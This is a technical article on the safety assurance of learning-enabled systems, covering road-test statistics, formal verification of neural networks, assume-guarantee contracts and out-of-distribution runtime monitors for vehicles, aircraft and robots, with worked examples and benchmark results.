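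At 80% confidence, driving more clean miles in city A at first reduces the distance needed in B, but then increases it without limit. A very long clean record fits well with the possibility that the car is nearly perfect in A and unacceptable in B, and the assessor's only grounds for ruling this out are a general belief that B is no worse. To justify high confidence, someone has to compare the two cities' roads, weather and traffic, and that comparison can miss differences nobody has thought of.

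The same calculation applies if A and B are two versions of the software. Waymo's comparison pools every version that has driven without a human at the wheel, and the company acknowledges that splitting the miles into smaller groups would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but the pooled result is weaker evidence about a version released this week. Even at 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would need more than 16 months on the same software to drive 275 million miles without a death.

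Disengagements are the occasions when control passes from a test car's software to its human driver. Zhao and colleagues examined 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found that statistical models could help to forecast how often disengagements would happen, which is useful for planning tests. But they warn against treating a falling rate as evidence of safety. As the software improves, test drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may fail to take over when they should. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements may also reduce them in ways that don't make the car any safer.

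## Can formal proofs cover conditions that nobody specified?

Formal verification uses mathematical proofs, which can cover infinitely many inputs at once, including ones that appeared in neither training nor testing. Road testing covers only the situations that a fleet meets. However, engineers must describe the inputs precisely before they can prove anything about them, which is much easier for some components than for others.

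### What a verifier proves

Engineers give the verifier, a computer program, a trained network N with frozen weights, a set X of inputs, and a property P that the output should have. The claim to prove is

for every x in X, N(x) satisfies P

The verifier searches X for an input that violates P. It finds such a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

As a small example, suppose a network with two neurons sets the construction-site robot's speed. The input x is the clear distance ahead in metres, and the output y is the speed in metres per second. Each neuron is a rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

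h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the engineers want to prove that the robot never exceeds 0.5 m/s when the clear distance is between 0 and 0.5 metres. They can calculate bounds on the network's output for the whole range at once. Since x lies in [0, 0.5], so does h₁. x − 1 lies in [−1, −0.5], so it is always negative and h₂ is 0. The speed y therefore lies in [0, 0.5], which completes the proof. The proof covers every distance in the range, including values such as 0.337 metres that the engineers may never have tested.

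Suppose the goal is to prove that the speed y never exceeds 1 m/s for distances x from 0 to 3 metres. The first neuron's output, h₁, lies in [0, 3] and the second's, h₂, lies in [0, 2], so their difference y lies in [−2, 3]. This range is too wide to prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample. No distance produces the upper limit of 3, because that would take both h₁ = 3, which needs x = 3, and h₂ = 0, which needs x to be at most 1.

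Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x is at most 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is more than 1, both neurons are active and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

A network with n such neurons can require up to 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. The tool it introduced delayed splitting neurons into cases for as long as possible, and often had to split only about 10% of them. Today's leading tools bound each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs, so they keep track of how different neurons depend on the same inputs. They split into cases only where those bounds are too loose.

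### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Katz and colleagues tried their tool on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace the table of more than 2 gigabytes that the system had used to turn sensor measurements into advice. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

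Because every input is a physical quantity, engineers can write a condition such as "the other aircraft is directly ahead" as ranges of numbers. Katz and colleagues chose ranges for this condition and proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" within them. The proof covers every point in those ranges, while the 1.5 million simulated encounters that earlier certification work relied on left gaps between the tested points.

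This is a clear exception to the Michigan State claim, because the response to an input missing from training is not uncertain if someone has proved what it will be. The engineers need to know that the input lies in the set X, but the training data need not contain anything like it.

Developers also need to choose the right property to verify. Katz and colleagues checked that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They found that 35 networks violated this property, but later decided that the specification was wrong and the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Another counterexample revealed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

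Verification tools are now fast enough for networks this small. In 2017, a tool took about 110 hours in total to prove one property for 41 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

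None of these proofs shows that following the advice always avoids a collision, a question that Katz and colleagues left open. The five inputs describe only one other aircraft, so engineers can't use them to state a property about two approaching at once. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give the proven advice for a situation that the aircraft is not in.

### Why cameras are harder

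The corresponding claim for the robot's detector would be "for every image that shows a person, the detector reports a person". X would be the set of all images that show a person, and nobody has a formula for that set. A formula that could decide whether a given image belongs to the set would be a perfect person detector.

Engineers therefore usually prove a more limited property of image networks, called local robustness. They choose a photograph x₀ and a small number ε, and try to prove that the network gives the same label to every image x that satisfies

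|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

This set contains an enormous number of images, but they all look almost the same as x₀. Increasing ε until the set includes dusty images doesn't work. Suppose a worker's jacket has a brightness of 40 and the background 140, on a scale from 0 to 255. With ε = 50, the set includes an image in which both have a brightness of 90, so the worker disappears. A detector could satisfy the property only by reporting a person in a plain grey image, so a faster verifier would not help.

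A formula for the condition works better. A simple model of haze mixes every pixel with the brightness a of the haze:

x′ᵢ = t x₀ᵢ + (1 − t)a

Here, t is the share of light from the scene that reaches the camera. Engineers can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer and try to prove that the detector finds the worker for every t from 0.6 to 1. This proof would cover every dust density in that range, whereas Langford could test only a selection of dust clouds.

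But the proof would apply only to haze that fits the formula, and only to the photographs the engineers supplied. They could extend the formula to include distance, lamplight and the shape of the cloud, but they would still have no formula for all dust or all fog.

### What current tools can handle

The competition's organisers run every tool on the same problems, using computers of equal cost. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results for several groups of problems. A network's parameters are its weights and biases.

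| Task | Parameters per network | Inputs in the set | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled or penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ranges of five physical quantities | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm | 93 | 6 | 1 |
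| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Changes of up to 1 to 15 in every pixel value | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 of full brightness | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Bensalem and colleagues wrote in 2023 that methods based on approximate bounds could handle networks with up to about 10,000 hidden neurons. The VGG16 results show that tools can now prove some properties of far larger networks. Smaller networks can also be difficult. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16 but use more complicated operations, and the winner left 77 of their 200 problems unsettled. Those problems were also harder than average, because their proposers had removed the ones a simple method could prove. Zheng and colleagues still describe both the computation and the specification as severe challenges for the very large models now entering vehicles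 and robots.

The sets of inputs that proofs cover are a greater limitation for untrained conditions. Proving that a classifier tolerates a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre gives little evidence about how it will perform if somebody knocks the camera sideways. The traffic-sign networks read between 82% and 96% of ordinary German test signs correctly, yet the winning verification tool found pixel changes that caused errors in 36 of 45 problems and proved none of the other nine safe.

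Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this can reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. One network, trained to tolerate brightness changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. A network with the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5%.

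The verifiers can also be wrong. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The proofs may all be correct, but the proposers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so this set is poor at exposing false proofs. Rounding can also cause errors, because many methods assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check. A safety case could then depend on that checker instead of the verifier. This would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second and which researchers at Stony Brook University built largely with an AI coding tool.

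### Steering an aircraft on generated images

To prove that a taxiing aircraft stays on the taxiway, engineers have to analyze the whole control loop, in which the aircraft's position affects the camera image, the image determines the steering, and the steering determines the next position. They have equations for how the aircraft moves, but not for what image the camera will capture from each position.

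Studies of TaxiNet, a vision-based taxiing system, deal with this by replacing the camera with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. In the version that Ladner and colleagues describe, the generator takes four numbers. Two are the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The other two, z₁ and z₂, range from −0.8 to 0.8 and stand for changes in the surroundings. Researchers join the generator to the controller to make a single network:

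steering = controller(generator(p, θ, z₁, z₂))

The verifier then has to consider only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. In the competition's version, its task is to show that a simple linear model approximates this network closely enough in each small region of inputs:

Ax + b + L ≤ y ≤ Ax + b + U

Here x is the list of inputs and y is the network's output. A and b define the linear model, and L and U are the lower and upper error margins. Nine tools settled all 60 of these problems, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to one. Engineers can combine proven linear models with the equations of motion to calculate every position the aircraft could reach next. They repeat the calculation to check whether any reachable position is off the taxiway.

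The result applies to a real aircraft only if the generator represents the camera well enough. For every real image at a given p and θ, some permitted values of z₁ and z₂ must generate an image that leads to the same steering. These two numbers must therefore account for all the effects of sun, rain, tyre marks and fresh paint. If the generator's training images included no snow, there is no reason to expect it to produce snow for any values of z₁ and z₂. The verifier cannot detect this omission because its only source of images is the generator.

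Generated images can also make a counterexample hard to interpret. In another group of problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The winner found 12 cases in which the estimate could fall outside the permitted range and proved that it stayed within the range in 8 others. An estimate outside the range could mean that the second network misjudged the distance or that the generator drew the vehicle in the wrong place.

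A perception contract avoids modelling images by putting a limit on the perception error instead. Suppose the network estimates the aircraft's sideways position as p + e, and the contract says that the error e is never more than 1 metre in either direction. In a simplified controller that removes half of the estimated offset every second,

p_next = p − ½(p + e) = ½p − ½e

so |p_next| ≤ ½|p| + ½. An aircraft that starts 5 metres from the centre line is at most 3 metres away after one second and 2 metres away after two, and the limit keeps falling towards 1 metre. If the taxiway extends 10 metres on each side, the aircraft never leaves it.

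This proof covers conditions that nobody specified, as long as they keep the error within 1 metre. If an unexpected patch of snow shifts the estimate by 60 centimetres, the guarantee still applies. But it would not apply if snow hid the centre line and the network followed the edge of a ploughed strip, producing a constant error of −12 metres. An aircraft that started on the centre line would then be 6 metres away after one second, 9 metres after two and 10.5 metres after three, which would put it off the taxiway.

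The engineers still need evidence for the limit of 1 metre. Zheng and colleagues mention recent work that derives error limits statistically and lets them vary with the system's state. Such limits depend on the sampled images, so, like other test results, they may not hold when conditions change.

### If the assumption holds, so does the guarantee

Both approaches lead to an assume-guarantee contract, under which the system satisfies G if the environment satisfies A. In the last example, A is that the perception error stays within 1 metre, and G is that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. If a condition missing from training breaks A, the aircraft may still stay on the taxiway, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it.

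It follows that

P(G fails) ≤ P(A fails)

If conditions missing from training violate assumption A on one demand in ten thousand, a flawless proof still allows up to 100 failures per million demands, the same upper limit as a perfect score on familiar inputs. The proof makes it unnecessary to test guarantee G where A holds, but it doesn't help estimate how often A fails.

Bensalem and colleagues say absolute guarantees are infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. That is reasonable for a whole vehicle in an open environment, but the ACAS Xu proofs are absolute within their stated input ranges. It remains uncertain whether real conditions fall within those ranges and whether the sensors measure them accurately.

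Contracts also let engineers combine proofs about different components. One team might show that if visibility is at least 50 metres and the lens is clean, the position error is at most 1 metre. Another team's proof about steering can then rely on that error limit. Zheng and colleagues point out that if developers update a component and show that it still meets its contract, they may not have to verify the whole system again. If they retrain a perception network, however, they would need new evidence for the error limit.

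The components must also interpret the numbers they exchange in the same way. If the perception network measures position from the aircraft's nose and the controller treats it as the position of the main wheels, both can meet their own contracts while the aircraft drifts off the taxiway. Even when all the contracts fit together, the first still depends on an assumption about the world, such as adequate visibility, that no component can guarantee.

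Stating A explicitly shows engineers what a runtime monitor should check. The check may need to be indirect, because a monitor can't calculate the position error without knowing the aircraft's true position.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the world model

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed applying this kind of reasoning to AI systems more generally. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how the system and its surroundings can behave, the specification states what counts as safe, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that model.

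The world model only has to cover the future effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should overapproximate them, allowing for more than can really happen. For the construction-site robot, engineers might assume that a person can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. At its limit of 1 m/s, the robot needs half a second and 25 centimetres to stop. A person could cover 1.5 metres in that time. If the robot starts braking while everyone is more than 1.75 metres away, it will be stationary before anyone can reach it.

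This argument also applies to someone in fancy dress or carrying a ladder, even if the engineers considered neither. Overapproximation can therefore cover many unspecified conditions. But a cyclist at 6 metres per second moves faster than the argument assumes, and a model that contains only people provides no guarantee about trenches. The robot also has to detect people at the required distance, which may again depend on a learned component.

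The competition included a small example of a proof that relies on a learned world model. The proof is meant to show that a neural controller keeps a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, stable. It uses a Lyapunov function, which plays a role similar to energy. If the function's value always falls as the drone moves, the drone settles down. The proposers represented the drone's motion in two dimensions with a small neural network trained to approximate it. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and found counterexamples to the other 12. Those proofs apply to the learned model of the drone's motion, so engineers would need separate evidence that a real drone moves the same way, for example in a gust of wind or with a damaged rotor.

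Bloomfield and Rushby judged guaranteed safe AI speculative in 2025. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers a partial answer. It proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they gain experience and also build a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. It argues that combining learning with verification is feasible, citing research on learned world models for which researchers can estimate the abstraction error, or how much accuracy the simplified model loses.

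That evidence makes the proposal more plausible for systems whose surroundings engineers can describe with a few variables. The judgement still seems fair for a car in traffic or a robot on a construction site. An error measured on past experience doesn't limit how wrong the model could be in a condition the agent has never met, so a guarantee for that condition would need some other reason to trust the model.

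## Can a system notice that it is outside its training experience?

If dust breaks the assumption behind a proof about the construction-site robot, the robot can still avoid harm by detecting the change in time and slowing down or stopping. A runtime monitor checks a component's inputs, internal state or outputs during operation. Many runtime monitors are out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which measure how much each input differs from the training data and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. Developers usually have to build these detectors from the training data alone, because they have no examples of the conditions that worry them most.

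### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

The cheapest method uses the network's own output. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score z, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The detector raises an alarm when the highest probability is low. Logits of 8 for "person", 2 for "vehicle" and 1 for "pallet" give "person" a probability of 99.7%, so there is no alarm. But the probabilities always add up to 100% over the known classes, so a horse on the site has its probability divided among person, vehicle and pallet, and one of those can still get 99.7%. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, since 2, −4 and −5 give the same probabilities as 8, 2 and 1. A variant called the energy score, log Σ e^(zⱼ) over the logits zⱼ, keeps that level and gives 2.0 for the first set and 8.0 for the second. It still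 fails if the horse produces a large logit for "person".

Other detectors look at the layer before the last, where the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the new image's features u lie from the average μ of a class:

d² = (u − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (u − μ)

V is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together in the training images, so a deviation counts more in directions where those images hardly vary. Another detector, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them. But training encourages a network to discard information it doesn't need to predict its labels. If dust hides a worker and leaves only the features of an empty path, the image looks familiar.

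Bad training examples can also stretch the boxes. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, many of them outliers. When the team left such images out while fitting the boxes, the detector caught 77% of the network's errors, up from 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

A more expensive method runs several networks, trained with different random seeds, and measures how much they disagree:

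disagreement = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an image is ambiguous and four networks each give a 50% probability that it shows a person, both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If two networks give 100% and two give 0%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 1 bit. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, as the 50 copies of ResNet-50 might in dust.

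Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image x into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it as x̂. An autoencoder trained in clear air should rebuild clear scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector uses the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² as its score. The score can be high for reasons unrelated to the task, such as fine detail on a road sign. It can also be low for an unfamiliar image that is easy to rebuild, perhaps a plain grey cloud of dust.

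### From a score to an alarm

None of these scores comes with an obvious threshold. Inductive conformal anomaly detection sets one by ranking each new input against familiar ones.

1. The developers shuffle their data and hold back n examples as a calibration set.
2. They build the detector from the rest, so that the calibration examples are new to it.
3. They compute a nonconformity score for each calibration example, with higher scores for stranger examples, and store the results.
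4. In operation, the monitor scores the new input in the same way and counts how many calibration scores are at least as large. If that number is k, then p = (k + 1) / (n + 1).
5. The monitor raises an alarm if p is no larger than a chosen limit ε.

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, p = (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A monitor with ε set to 0.01 would raise an alarm.

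The added 1 counts the new input itself. If the new input is exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 are equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any rank, so the chance that it is among the top five is 5 in 1,000. The probability of a false alarm, averaged over the possible calibration sets, is therefore at most ε, no matter what the score measures or how well it measures it.

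In video, a low false-alarm rate per image can still produce too many false alarms. A camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour, so ε = 0.005 allows an average of 360 false alarms an hour. Limiting them to an average of one an hour requires an ε of 1/72,000. Because p cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), the developers would then need at least 71,999 calibration images.

The guarantee places no limit on missed detections. Developers could replace the score with a random number and the false-alarm rate would still be at most ε. With ε = 0.005, this monitor would raise an alarm on about 0.5% of images, whether clear or dusty. The monitor's ability to detect dust depends entirely on the score, and only tests with dust can measure it.

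Exchangeability is also hard to achieve on a moving robot. Successive images are nearly identical, so false alarms tend to come in bursts. A calibration set collected in June also may not match ordinary working conditions in November.

### Rain, painted lines and a new neighbourhood

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, Vanderbilt University, 2022) describes tests of conformal detectors in the driving simulator CARLA. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. One network estimated the distance from camera images and another controlled the brakes. The simulator's rain setting runs from 0 to 100, but the training images used only values between 0 and 20. On test images from that range, the distance estimates were wrong by 0.56 metres on average. In one run with heavier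 rain, the error grew to almost 9 metres and the car hit the one in front. The rain affected only the images and did not make the road slippery.

One detector used an autoencoder that can rebuild the same image in several slightly different ways, which gives several p-values for each image. The other used a network trained to map all familiar images close to a single point. Its score is the distance from that point, and it pooled the p-values of the last 10 to 20 images. Both detectors combined their p-values into one number:

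M = ∫₀¹ Πₖ b pₖ^(b−1) db

M becomes large only if many of the p-values are small. At b = 0.5, for example, a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the product by about 0.7, and a p-value of 0.005 multiplies it by about 7. Ten p-values of 0.005 multiply it by more than 300 million. The autoencoder version also accumulated evidence from one image to the next, so a single odd image was less likely to trigger the alarm.

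Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 approaches, and in 92 of them the rain went beyond the training range. With some settings, the detectors caught all 92 and raised false alarms in 0 to 2 of the other 108 runs, depending on the setting. Their average delay was 12 to 24 images, or 0.6 to 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 17 to 33 metres. Other settings, tuned to give no false alarms, missed up to 2 of the 92. The delay is counted from when the rain setting passed 20, when the distance error was still small, so part of it may be harmless.

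These results are probably somewhat better than the detector would achieve in use. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for thresholds that gave short delays and few false alarms, apparently on the same 200 runs that they report. The search also included runs in rain, the unfamiliar condition being tested, but developers would have no runs from a condition that nobody had thought of. The conformal guarantee does not cover the final alarms, because the p-values omit the added 1 that it requires and, as Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge, are not independent.

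Comparing each image directly with the stored training images took about 2 seconds of computing time, far too long for the braking camera, which takes an image every 50 milliseconds. The single-point detector took about 2.4 milliseconds. The autoencoder took 31 milliseconds with ten reconstructions but 65 with twenty, which was too slow on the researchers' computer to keep up with the camera.

Cai and Koutsoukos's second experiment tested the detectors on end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering, acceleration and braking. In the simulation, an attacker painted black lines on the road to mislead the network. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs with painted lines, and the car crashed in 69 of them. Cai and Koutsoukos give no table of delays or false alarms for this experiment, so the perfect detection rate is hard to interpret.

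Another test used real recordings from Ford test vehicles. The training images showed freeways, overpasses and bridges in cloudy weather, and the unfamiliar ones showed residential streets in sunshine. Across 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar clips of 20 seconds each, the detectors raised no false alarms and missed at most one unfamiliar clip. Average detection delays ranged from 1.4 to 2.3 seconds. This is good evidence that the method works on real cameras when the change is large. However, weather and road type changed together, so the test does not show whether the detectors would react to either change on its own.

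### Could a better detector catch every novelty?

Rain, painted lines and residential streets are three kinds of novelty out of very many. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect whatever comes along. Their unfamiliar inputs belong to classes that training did not include, like the horse on the construction site. The algorithm receives n labelled examples of familiar inputs and none of unfamiliar ones. In use, an unknown fraction α of the inputs are unfamiliar, and the overall risk is

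R(α) = (1 − α) R_in + α R_out

R_in is the detector's average loss on familiar inputs, which it must classify correctly, and R_out is its average loss on unfamiliar inputs, which it must reject. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's average risk approaches the best achievable risk as the number of training examples n grows, at a single rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

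The algorithm never sees unfamiliar data, so the detector it produces cannot depend on α, and a graph of its risk against α is a straight line. To match the best achievable risk at every α, that best risk must also form a straight line:

min R(α) = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out

This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose 10% of the familiar images and 10% of the unfamiliar ones show the same dim shapes, and every other image is easy to classify as familiar or unfamiliar. A detector that accepts the dim shapes makes no errors on familiar images, and one that rejects them makes none on unfamiliar images, so the right-hand side is zero. But no detector can both accept and reject them, so the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of 10% of α and 10% of 1 − α, which is 5% at α = 0.5. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't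 be learned from the training data.

Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, for standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this case if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this result offers little practical assurance to a developer who has 5,000 of them.

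Detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both subject and style. A detector can therefore do well on obviously unfamiliar images and still do badly on the dim shape that might be a worker. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Two later papers tested how far the limits extend. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar limits for AUC, a score that many benchmarks report. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary with the distributions. Some impossible cases then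 become possible, but others remain impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. This relaxation is of limited use in a safety case, because developers cannot tell when they have collected enough examples if the number needed depends on unfamiliar data that nobody has.

### New inputs and wrong answers

A perfect novelty detector would still miss some errors, because a network also makes mistakes on images much like those in its training set. Conversely, an alarm does not always mean a crash will follow. In the painted-line experiment, 36 of the 105 alarms came in runs without one. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should be judged by how well it catches wrong answers. They define a network's scope as the set of inputs it gets right, and call the task of rejecting everything else out-of-model-scope detection.

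One of their examples uses a network that classifies small photographs. It classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness, and 37.9% after a large one. It is unclear at which brightness an image stops being in-distribution. If the moderately brightened images count as out-of-distribution, a perfect novelty detector given 1,000 of them and 1,000 originals would reject all the brightened images and none of the originals. It would catch 196 errors, miss the 63 among the originals, and discard 804 correct answers.

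The team tested this more widely with three image collections, two network designs and nine kinds of OOD data for each collection, for a total of 54 scenarios. The OOD data included new classes, altered images (brighter, blurred or pixelated) and adversarial attacks, which are deliberate changes meant to cause errors. The researchers knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. With new classes, where every answer must be wrong, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

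Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors, four that used the network's output scores and two that used its features. The ranking depended on whether the task was to catch errors or novel inputs. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at catching novelty. This is strong evidence against choosing a monitor by its novelty-detection score. The comparison is less informative about how many errors the monitors would catch in service, because the researchers set most of the monitors' thresholds to whatever worked best on each labelled test set.

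Judging monitors by whether they catch a model's errors still leaves the problem of untrained conditions, because the test can only include errors on images that somebody collected. Guérin and colleagues recommend including out-of-distribution images in such tests for this reason. A related approach trains a second model, called a behaviour oracle, to predict how well the monitored model will perform.

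Novelty matters for assurance even when the answer is right, because the safety case may contain no evidence about the new condition. Operators learn from an alarm that they are relying on luck or on an untested ability to generalise. Hodge and colleagues give OOD detection a broad purpose that covers both targets and includes finding anomalous inputs, model uncertainty and unsafe outputs.

### Predicting the danger directly

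A wrong answer from one component may also be harmless to the whole system. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes monitoring the safety requirement itself. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, changing gravity or the pole's length or mass quickly made the cart's movements very unlike those in training. Yet in many of these settings, where a novelty detector would have raised an alarm, a small network still kept the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within its limits.

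Their monitor takes a vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings and predicts the next five. It then calculates the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts the required safety distance. The result, ρ̂, is the predicted clearance, and a negative value means that the vehicle will come too close. Because the prediction may be wrong, the monitor raises an alarm whenever ρ̂ is less than a margin C, which it calculates from its recent prediction errors. The margin covers a share 1 − δₜ of those errors, and the monitor adjusts δₜ at every step:

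δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set the target δ to 0.1 and the step size γ to 0.005. Each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one failure, so in the long run the margin is too small about one time in ten. This method, adaptive conformal prediction, does not assume exchangeability and works for any sequence of conditions.

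However, the guarantee concerns an average over time. For these settings, it limits the share of failures in T steps to 0.1 + 21/T. In a run of 200 steps, the margin could therefore be too small up to 41 times, and all 41 could occur just before a collision.

The monitor can also learn during operation. It saves the cases it predicted badly, trains additional predictors on them, and later uses whichever predictor best fits the current situation. One test used a simulated small-scale car in a corridor, whose controller lost some lidar readings or received noisy ones. The other used a simulated race car that met more traffic than in training. The table shows the harshest version of each test. Recall is the share of dangerous approaches that the monitor predicted, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and warnings came at most five steps ahead.

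| Test | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Average warning, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar rays missing | Prediction only | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With adaptive margin | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | With margin and learning | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Noisy lidar | Prediction only | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | With adaptive margin | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| | With margin and learning | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Five other cars instead of one | Prediction only | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
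| | With adaptive margin | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | With margin and learning | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The monitor's best results depend on learning from the new condition, so they do not show how it performs when it first encounters such a condition. When lidar rays were missing, the version without that learning caught only 56% of dangerous approaches.

Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles. When they removed lidar readings, the car's controller lost that input, but the monitor still had the exact positions of the car and the walls. This lets them study prediction separately from perception, but it leaves out missed obstacles, the failure that matters most on the dusty site. If the robot's camera misses a worker and no other sensor detects him, he is not in the monitor's list of obstacles, and the predicted clearance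 can be large when he is a metre away.

### A benchmark score in a safety argument

In the earlier case, one input in ten thousand came from an untrained condition, and the component could fail up to 101 times per million inputs. A detector that caught 99% of untrained inputs would reduce this limit to about 2 per million, as the range finder would, provided the robot always responded safely to an alarm. The safety case would then need evidence for the 99% figure. A benchmark measures detection only on the novel inputs its makers chose. If the detector caught 99% of those but only half of the untrained inputs on the real site, the limit would be about 51 per million.

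Benchmarks can also overstate how often alarms will be correct. Suppose a detector catches 99% of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on 0.5% of familiar ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, more than 99% of its alarms are correct. If only 100 in a million inputs are unfamiliar in operation, the detector raises 99 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 50 is correct. Its AUC would be the same in both cases, because AUC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Operators who find that 49 in 50 alarms are false may start to ignore alarms or raise the threshold.

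The same score can support a narrower claim about dust on sites like this one. If the detector raises an alarm in all of 299 independent encounters with real dust on such sites, its developers can claim a detection rate of at least 99%, using the same calculation as for the road encounters earlier. They would have to fix the threshold beforehand, and the alarms would have to come early enough for the robot to stop. Hodge and colleagues describe a development process in which independent testers check a model before deployment, using data kept separate from the training set. An engineer could reasonably ask for the same check on the monitor, since it is usually a learned component too.

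Hodge and colleagues also want detection to operate at several levels, including the data, the interactions between agents and the wider environment. They note that the data can shift when a sensor mount loosens or when a software module assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. An image detector might react to vibration from the loose mount, but it would miss the unit error because it has no access to the temperature reading.

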